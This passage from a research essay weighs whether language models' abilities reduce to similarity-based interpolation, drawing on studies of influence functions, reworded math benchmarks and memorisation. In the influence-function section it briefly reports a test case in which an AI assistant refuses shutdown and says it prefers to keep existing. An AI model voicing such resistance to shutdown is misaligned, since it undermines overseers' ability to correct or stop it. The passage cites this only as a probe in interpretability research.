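Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein made the most sweeping version of this case in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020). A scientist might look for a short equation that generated the data and holds everywhere, whereas a direct-fit model adjusts huge numbers of parameters to huge numbers of observations and then interpolates. Such a model can be very accurate within the range its data cover densely and useless outside it. The paper proposes that brains, like artificial networks, learn largely by direct fit, and that this works because everyday experience samples the relevant range thoroughly. Its argument is theoretical and doesn't demonstrate that brains work this way.

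If they are right, the interpolation account applies to people as well as to models. Grzankowski and colleagues say that in such cases the debunker must either accept that the same reasoning debunks human abilities or explain why it applies only to machines. Few critics want to deny that people can recognise faces on the grounds that they do it by interpolation. Critics face the same choice with exemplar models of human categorisation.

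People make mistakes that seem to come from similarity. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues note that early and smaller language models made the same mistake. When a person makes it, we treat it as a slip by someone who has the knowledge. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. A critic has this habit if they excuse such an error in a person but take a single one to show that a model has no knowledge.

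The critic can still explain the difference by denying that the account fits people equally well. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) argues that people build causal models of the world that support explanation and understanding, and that machines will have to do the same rather than only recognise patterns. This would be a real difference, but some of the evidence for it is now weaker. As Millière and Buckner point out, researchers used to cite machines' inability to learn from a few examples as a sign that people do more than recognise patterns, and language models have since become good at learning from a few examples in a prompt.

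The parity argument shows that if relying on similarity is enough by itself to discount models' competence, it discounts people's too. It doesn't show that models are as able as people, because two learners can both rely on similarity but compare things in very different respects, as the two machines trained on modular addition did. A critic can therefore accept everything in *Direct Fit to Nature* and still hold that people have the better measure of similarity. That claim is about what people and models have each learned, so it has to be tested task by task.

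### Novelty, reach and understanding

"It's only similarity" can be aimed at different targets, and a critic may hit one of them while missing the others.

The description most easily undercuts the claim that the mechanism is new. Attention is a form of kernel smoothing, so anyone who thought that language models run on a wholly new principle should be less impressed by the principle. But as Shalizi's reaction to "just kernel smoothing" suggests, this takes nothing away from what the models can do, just as the age of long multiplication doesn't make its answers any less correct.

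The reach of an ability is the range of cases it covers. A critic can also show that this range is narrower than it seems, but only by showing what the model's particular measure of similarity leaves out, as with the machine that failed on doubles.

Understanding is harder to assess because people disagree about what it requires. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026), which discusses neural networks as scientific models, states that "interpolation does not constitute inference". This resembles what Grzankowski and colleagues call an exclusion argument. The critic claims that the model lacks something that inference or understanding requires, and so doesn't need to offer a better explanation of the model's answers. The critic must still show that the requirement is real and that the model fails to meet it.

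There is a well-known case in which similarity and inference coincide. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, treat generalising from an example as a problem of probability, whether a doctor is judging which hormone levels are healthy or a robin is judging which worms are good to eat. Suppose we know that the healthy levels are three consecutive whole numbers, but not which three, and that one healthy patient has a level of 60. The healthy range must be 58–60, 59–61 or 60–62, and if these are equally likely, the chance that another level is healthy is as follows:

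| Level | Ranges that include it | Chance that it is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 61 | 2 of 3 | ⅔ |
| 62 | 1 of 3 | ⅓ |
| 63 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The chance falls steadily with distance from 60, as it would with a kernel. Judging by these numbers alone, it is right to say both that the doctor "just goes by similarity" and that the doctor weighs hypotheses against the evidence. If a second healthy patient has a level of 62, only the range 60–62 remains. The chance for 61 rises to 1, and the chance for 59 drops to 0, although 59 is still right next to a healthy example. A fixed kernel that adds up the similarities to the two patients would not produce these changes, but a similarity measure that adapts to the examples could. So some interpolation, but not all, amounts to probabilistic inference.

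Other definitions of inference are stricter or looser. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) defends a minimal definition, on which an inference is a transition between representations that we can evaluate as more or less rational. Comparison in a learned space could easily meet it. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, explains that researchers who study animals contrast inference with learned association and look for signs such as success on the first trial. In one experiment, apes knew that one of two cups held food. When they saw that one cup was empty, many chose the other at once. First-trial success is hard to test in a language model, since what looks like a first trial may have been in its training text.

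Many philosophers demand more. Paul Boghossian requires that a thinker take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion for that reason. Melis explains that this threatens a regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means accepting a further proposition, that proposition seems to become another premise, and the thinker must then accept that the expanded set of premises supports the conclusion. Melis therefore looks for a way to appreciate the support without reflection, as animals and young children could.

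If the stricter requirement is correct and language models don't meet it, then they make no inferences in this sense. But a program that multiplied by the method taught in school would also fail the requirement, and it doesn't use similarity at all. If the program doesn't understand multiplication, the reason can't be that it compares its input with examples.

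## What evidence would tell shallow similarity from abstract similarity?

Whether similarity takes anything away from a model's competence depends on what the model's measure registers. A shallow measure compares wording or other surface features. An abstract one compares what matters for the task, such as the relations between the quantities in a word problem. Training can produce either kind, as BERT's reliance on word overlap showed, so we need evidence about which kind a given model has. The two kinds lead to different predictions:

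| Test | If the measure is shallow | If the measure is abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Trace an answer to training texts | The texts share words with the question | The texts share its structure or its method |
| Reword a problem | Accuracy falls, or the old answer comes back | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Look inside the network | It has stored particular examples | It also has categories or rules that cover unseen cases |
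| Set a problem unlike the training texts | The model fails | The result depends on what the features record |

With word overlap as the measure, the fixed-kernel claim predicts failure on reworded or unfamiliar problems, so success on them refutes it. But that success is compatible with the learned-similarity claim, because training may have placed the new problems close to old ones in the feature space. Failure is also ambiguous, because it fits both a fixed measure and a shallow learned one.

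### Which training texts lie behind an answer?

If we could retrain a language model without a particular text, the change in its answers would show how much they had depended on that text. Retraining once for every text is far too expensive, so researchers estimate the change with influence functions, a technique from statistics:

1. They calculate the gradient of the model's error on the training text, which shows how the text pulls on each weight.
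2. They correct this gradient for curvature, which reflects how firmly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place.
3. They take the inner product with the gradient of the answer's log probability. The result estimates how much the text raised or lowered that probability.

Suppose a model has a single weight, fitted by least squares to ten numbers, so the weight is their average, 6. One of the numbers is 15. It pulls the weight up with a strength of 15 − 6 = 9, and the curvature for ten numbers is 10, so removing it should lower the weight by an estimated 9/10 = 0.9. The average of the other nine numbers is 5, so the actual drop is 1.

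Without the correction in step 2, the influence calculation is almost the tangent kernel from Domingos's theorem, evaluated at the end of training. An influence function is therefore a learned measure of similarity between training texts and answers, and we can examine what its high-ranking texts have in common with the question.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the method fast enough for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test case, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little else to do with it. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing" under their own authority.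 For the largest model, the top texts shared few words with the conversation but had a related theme. In one, a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and in another, a man is close to dying of thirst in a desert.

Both models had learned their measures of similarity, but the smaller model's was shallow on this question. Grosse and colleagues found that these measures generally became more abstract as models grew. They also found that a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order, which one wouldn't expect of a fully abstract measure.

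Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 40 factual questions with 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They ranked five million training documents by their influence on two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it occurred elsewhere in the five million documents. The top documents for these questions often showed how to solve that type of problem, as a formula or code.

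Ruis and colleagues found that a document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to slope questions with different numbers. This correlation alone would be weak evidence of abstract similarity, because questions of the same type share much of their wording. Shared wording is a weaker explanation for why code influences an answer written in English. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to reasoning is unlike retrieval. Their results are evidence against the models retrieving stored answers, but a document that demonstrates the right method may still be very similar to the question by a learned measure.

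### Can we trust the tracing?

All of this depends on whether influence functions find the right texts. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because of the approximations that large models require. They also point out that a model's weights can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour.

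Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on cases where they knew the answer. They trained one model on a collection of texts and another on the same collection without the sentences that had a certain property, such as mentioning both Paris and France. If only the first model got a question right, the removed sentences had presumably made the difference, and influence functions should identify them.

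For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences had the right property, compared with at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and 35% for facts. Many of the other sentences were still loosely relevant. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model with "the boy hurt himself". With facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both.

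Some of the errors came from the method. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length, which gave very short sentences too much weight, so fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." often ranked highly. Facts are also hard to isolate. Removing sentences about Warsaw could help a model name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, because the model became less likely to answer Warsaw.

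These results weaken one argument from Ruis and colleagues. If influence functions often miss the sentences that state a fact, an answer's absence from the top documents doesn't show that the model didn't use it. The contrast between the two kinds of question is more robust, because the same method found the answers to many factual questions.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, provide the best evidence so far, because they checked the tracing by retraining. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with 67 million parameters. A model had to prefer a correct sentence to an almost identical incorrect one, for example "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence with "herself". For each pattern, they set aside all the training sentences that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the collection.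 They then trained new models without those 60,000.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This was true of every pattern in each of the five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences with the most word overlap with the test questions lowered accuracy less. The influential sentences had only 1.15 to 1.33 times as much word overlap with the questions as the random ones, but they met parts of the pattern's structural definition at a median of 4.7 times the random rate.

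One pattern matches a reflexive pronoun with a subject that contains a relative clause. An influential sentence for this pattern was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," which has a subject and a matching pronoun but no relative clause. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on the other patterns by only 0.3.

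So even these small models learned grammar from sentences that resembled the test questions more in structure than in words, which counts against the fixed-kernel claim. The result also makes the learned-similarity claim more informative, since we now know something about what the measure responds to. It doesn't contradict the word matching that Grosse and colleagues saw in a larger model, because a model can have an abstract measure for grammar, which is part of every sentence, and a shallow one for a rare topic such as an AI's wish to survive. However, the drop was largest for patterns that the models had barely learned, so some of the influential sentences may have supported fragile habits rather than a grammatical rule.

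### The same problem with a different surface

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and changed the names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. The 25 models they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals. In a further test, they added a clause meant to be irrelevant, and the accuracy of GPT-4o, the best model, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Critics have since cited these results as proof that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

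Even taken at face value, the results don't fit lookup by word overlap. Suppose the answer to a problem is 31, and changing its numbers makes the answer 44. The variant shares nearly all its words with the original, so lookup would still return 31. Lookup would get almost every variant with a new answer wrong, but the models got many of them right. At most, the drops in accuracy could show that a model relied partly on a problem's surface features.

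Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, doubt that most of the 20 models depended on the surface of the problems. Fifty variants of one problem are not fifty independent observations, because a hard problem is usually hard in all its versions. When they allowed for this, only 8 models showed a statistically significant change in performance. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in half of those 8. With only 100 original problems, a small real effect could easily be missed, so the other 12 models may still have depended slightly on the surface.

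They also rewrote the worked examples in the prompt in four ways, two of which asked for a short computer program instead of a calculation. Five of the eight models then no longer showed a significant difference in any version. This suggests that no single weakness in "reasoning" explains the original result. Some models had trouble with arithmetic and others with keeping track of which number belonged to what.

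The larger drops came from the added clauses. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their clauses, so it used 945 new ones written by a language model. On the full set, accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024. But many of the clauses were not clearly irrelevant. If a problem gives a price and adds that the goods cost €12 each last month, a careful reader may wonder which price to use. A second language model classified only 117 of the clauses as irrelevant, such as the remark that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls. On those 117, accuracy dropped by between zero and two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

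GPT-4o was among the models that showed no clear drop, so the improvement can't be due only to better models, and at least part of the 2024 result came from the test. The repetition is somewhat circular, however, because a language model decided which clauses were ambiguous and may have excluded exactly those that mislead language models. Human judges would settle this better, but when another model did the sorting, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

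A stricter test would give credit for a question only if the model answers several close variants of it correctly. A model might answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% when it must answer all five variants of each correctly.

Random slips would produce a similar result, so this is not enough to show that small changes in a question still matter. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, is right five times in a row only 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). To show that the changes matter, one would have to compare errors on variants of a question with errors on exact repeats.

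### Rules and facts inside the network

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a task that requires both memorising and learning a rule, whereas critics often assume that a network does one or the other. Most training examples get their answer, +1 or −1, from a simple rule. The rest get a random answer, so the learner can only memorise them, just as people have to memorise that the past tense of "go" is "went". Nothing marks which examples are which. The learner must reproduce the random answers and apply the rule to new inputs.

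They first worked out what kernel machines with a fixed kernel can do when the inputs are random and have very many coordinates. Only two properties of the kernel matter, so we can use a simple one:

K = aρ + bρ²

ρ is the inner product of two inputs, scaled so that it is 1 for an input compared with itself. With 3,072 coordinates, ρ is typically about 0.018 in size for two different inputs, and ρ² is about 0.0003. The term bρ² therefore hardly matters except when the machine compares an example with itself, so it lets the machine store the answer to one example without disturbing its other answers. The term aρ connects different examples, and the machine uses it to learn the rule.

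If a is too small compared with b, the machine recalls every fact but learns the rule less well than it could. If a is too large, the machine needs a penalty on large coefficients to learn the rule as well as possible, and that penalty makes it fail to recall some of the facts. For machines that minimise squared error, one ratio between these extremes allows both full recall and the best learning of the rule. When a tenth of the examples are facts, that ratio is about 1.06. With twice as many rule examples as coordinates, a machine with this ratio recalls every fact and gets 20.8% of new cases wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. The gap widens with more data. Eventually, the kernel machine needs four times as many examples to halve its error, while the best possible method needs only twice as many.

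So even a machine with a fixed kernel can store arbitrary facts and apply a rule to new cases. Finding memorised text in a language model is therefore no evidence that the model lacks a rule. But this rule suited the kernel because it depended only on a weighted sum of the coordinates, which the term aρ captures.

To see what learning the features adds, Farné and colleagues trained networks on 6,144 photographs. The cats and dogs had correct labels, and 1,228 cars had random ones. After training, the researchers froze each network's features and refitted only the last layer, using penalties of different strengths. They then looked at the penalty that worked best for new cats and dogs:

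| Features | Result at the best penalty for new cats and dogs |
|---|---|
| Two layers, untrained | The network forgets many of the random car labels |
| Two layers, trained | Fewer errors on new animals and fewer forgotten cars |
| Four layers, trained | Still fewer errors on new animals and no forgotten cars |

The four-layer network needed only 432 features for this. Before training, the same number of features wasn't enough to fit the random labels, even without a penalty, so training must have put information about individual cars into the features. A learned measure of similarity can distinguish cats from dogs in general and also store arbitrary labels for individual cars, so we can't call it abstract or shallow as a whole. The experiment doesn't show how training achieves this, or whether language models do the same.

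Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, followed small transformers through training on invented languages. In one language, category M words always come before category N words, and category P words always come before category Q words. Each category has 50 words, and the training data left out some of the possible pairs.

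The researchers averaged the embeddings of the M words and those of the P words, then drew a line between the two averages. Points on this line don't correspond to any word. When the researchers put such a point into a sentence in place of a word, the smallest model soon predicted an N word next if the point was near the M end and a Q word if it was near the P end. In between, its predictions changed smoothly. The model had formed categories that were regions of its embedding space, including parts where no word in its training data lay.

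This is strong evidence for one version of the learned-similarity claim, because the researchers chose the similarity measure, distance along the line, without using the model's answers. It is also what we would expect from Chollet's description of interpolation in a learned space. The categories came from the training data, so the fixed-kernel claim doesn't apply.

In the largest model, the regions formed by step 300 but eventually disappeared. Much later in training, even the centre of the M region no longer led the model to predict an N word, though the model still usually predicted the right category after real words.

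A second language allowed a more exact measurement. Every sentence has six words, one from each of six ten-word categories, in one of two orders. A model that has learned nothing needs 6·log₂60 = 35.44 bits to encode a sentence, because it assigns equal probability to all 60 words at each position. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly needs log₂(2·10⁶) = 20.93 bits, which is 14.51 fewer. If a model saves more than 14.51 bits per sentence on its training sentences, it must have memorised something about those particular sentences.

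Early in training, all three models saved about the same number of bits on familiar and unfamiliar sentences, approaching 14.51 bits on each. The smallest model stayed near that figure. The larger two later saved more on familiar sentences and less on unfamiliar ones, so they learned the grammar first and memorised sentences afterwards.

The networks that learned modular addition did the reverse, memorising first and generalising much later. This may be because words of the same category in the invented languages have the same neighbours, so simple statistics reveal the categories, whereas similar-looking pairs in modular addition have different answers, so such statistics suggest wrong ones. If so, there is no general rule for when a network's measure of similarity is abstract, and one has to test each ability at the stage of training that matters. The larger models in the second study also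 went through their training sentences about 128 times, far more often than large language models go through most of their text, so the late decline may not occur in large language models.

### Problems far from the known examples

Chollet based his prediction that networks fail on anything really new partly on their mistakes in adding large numbers. The finding that larger numbers explained some of the drops in accuracy on GSM-Symbolic fits this prediction for small models of that period. The prediction is harder to check for current systems because they can write a program to do the sum, and a correct total is then no evidence of how the network itself would add.

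The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that, for new puzzles, the prediction holds only for networks working without much help. The same model did far better once additional software made it test its guesses about the rules.

Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, tried to make novelty as pure as possible. They drew very simple artificial languages at random and asked models to continue a sequence. In one language, each letter comes with a 1 if the number of a's so far is even and a 0 if it is odd. The model sees a sequence such as

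a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a

and has to supply the next digit. The researchers compared the models with a lookup that takes the last few characters, here "1a0a", finds where they occurred before, and copies what followed. In this case it finds one earlier occurrence, followed by a 1, which is correct.

Every language model in the study, including the August 2025 version of GPT-5, did worse than this kind of lookup. The lookup uses a fixed and very shallow measure of similarity, and the models would have done as well if they had applied that measure competently to their prompts. The result is evidence against both the fixed-kernel claim and the models' competence at this task. The transformer architecture can't explain the result, because in earlier work transformers trained on languages of this kind learned even harder ones from examples. The models seem to have lacked a suitable way of comparing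 the symbols in an unfamiliar sequence. We don't know from this study whether the much stronger models of late 2026 still lack it.

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because nobody has published their solutions. The OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem therefore can't have looked the answer up. Blindly recombining familiar passages would not have worked either, because an argument of 1,000 steps with only two plausible options at each would have about 10³⁰¹ combinations to try. Something in the model must have guided its choices very well. This is strong evidence against the fixed-kernel claim, at least for this model. But the model may have chosen each promising step because, by a learned and highly abstract measure, the situation resembled one in a known proof. Mathematicians often find proofs this way too. A single solution also doesn't show that models are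 generally inventive.

We don't know how far the problems were from the training data by the models' own measures, either in this success or in the failures on random languages, so neither result can confirm or refute the learned-similarity claim. For modular addition, Tomàs and colleagues knew the measure and could predict exactly which new sums their machine would get right. A similar test of a language model might use gradients to calculate how similar each new problem is to the training texts, then use those similarities to predict the model's errors before anyone has seen its answers. If the model solved the distant problems as often as the close ones, the claim that it works by that particular similarity would be hard to defend.
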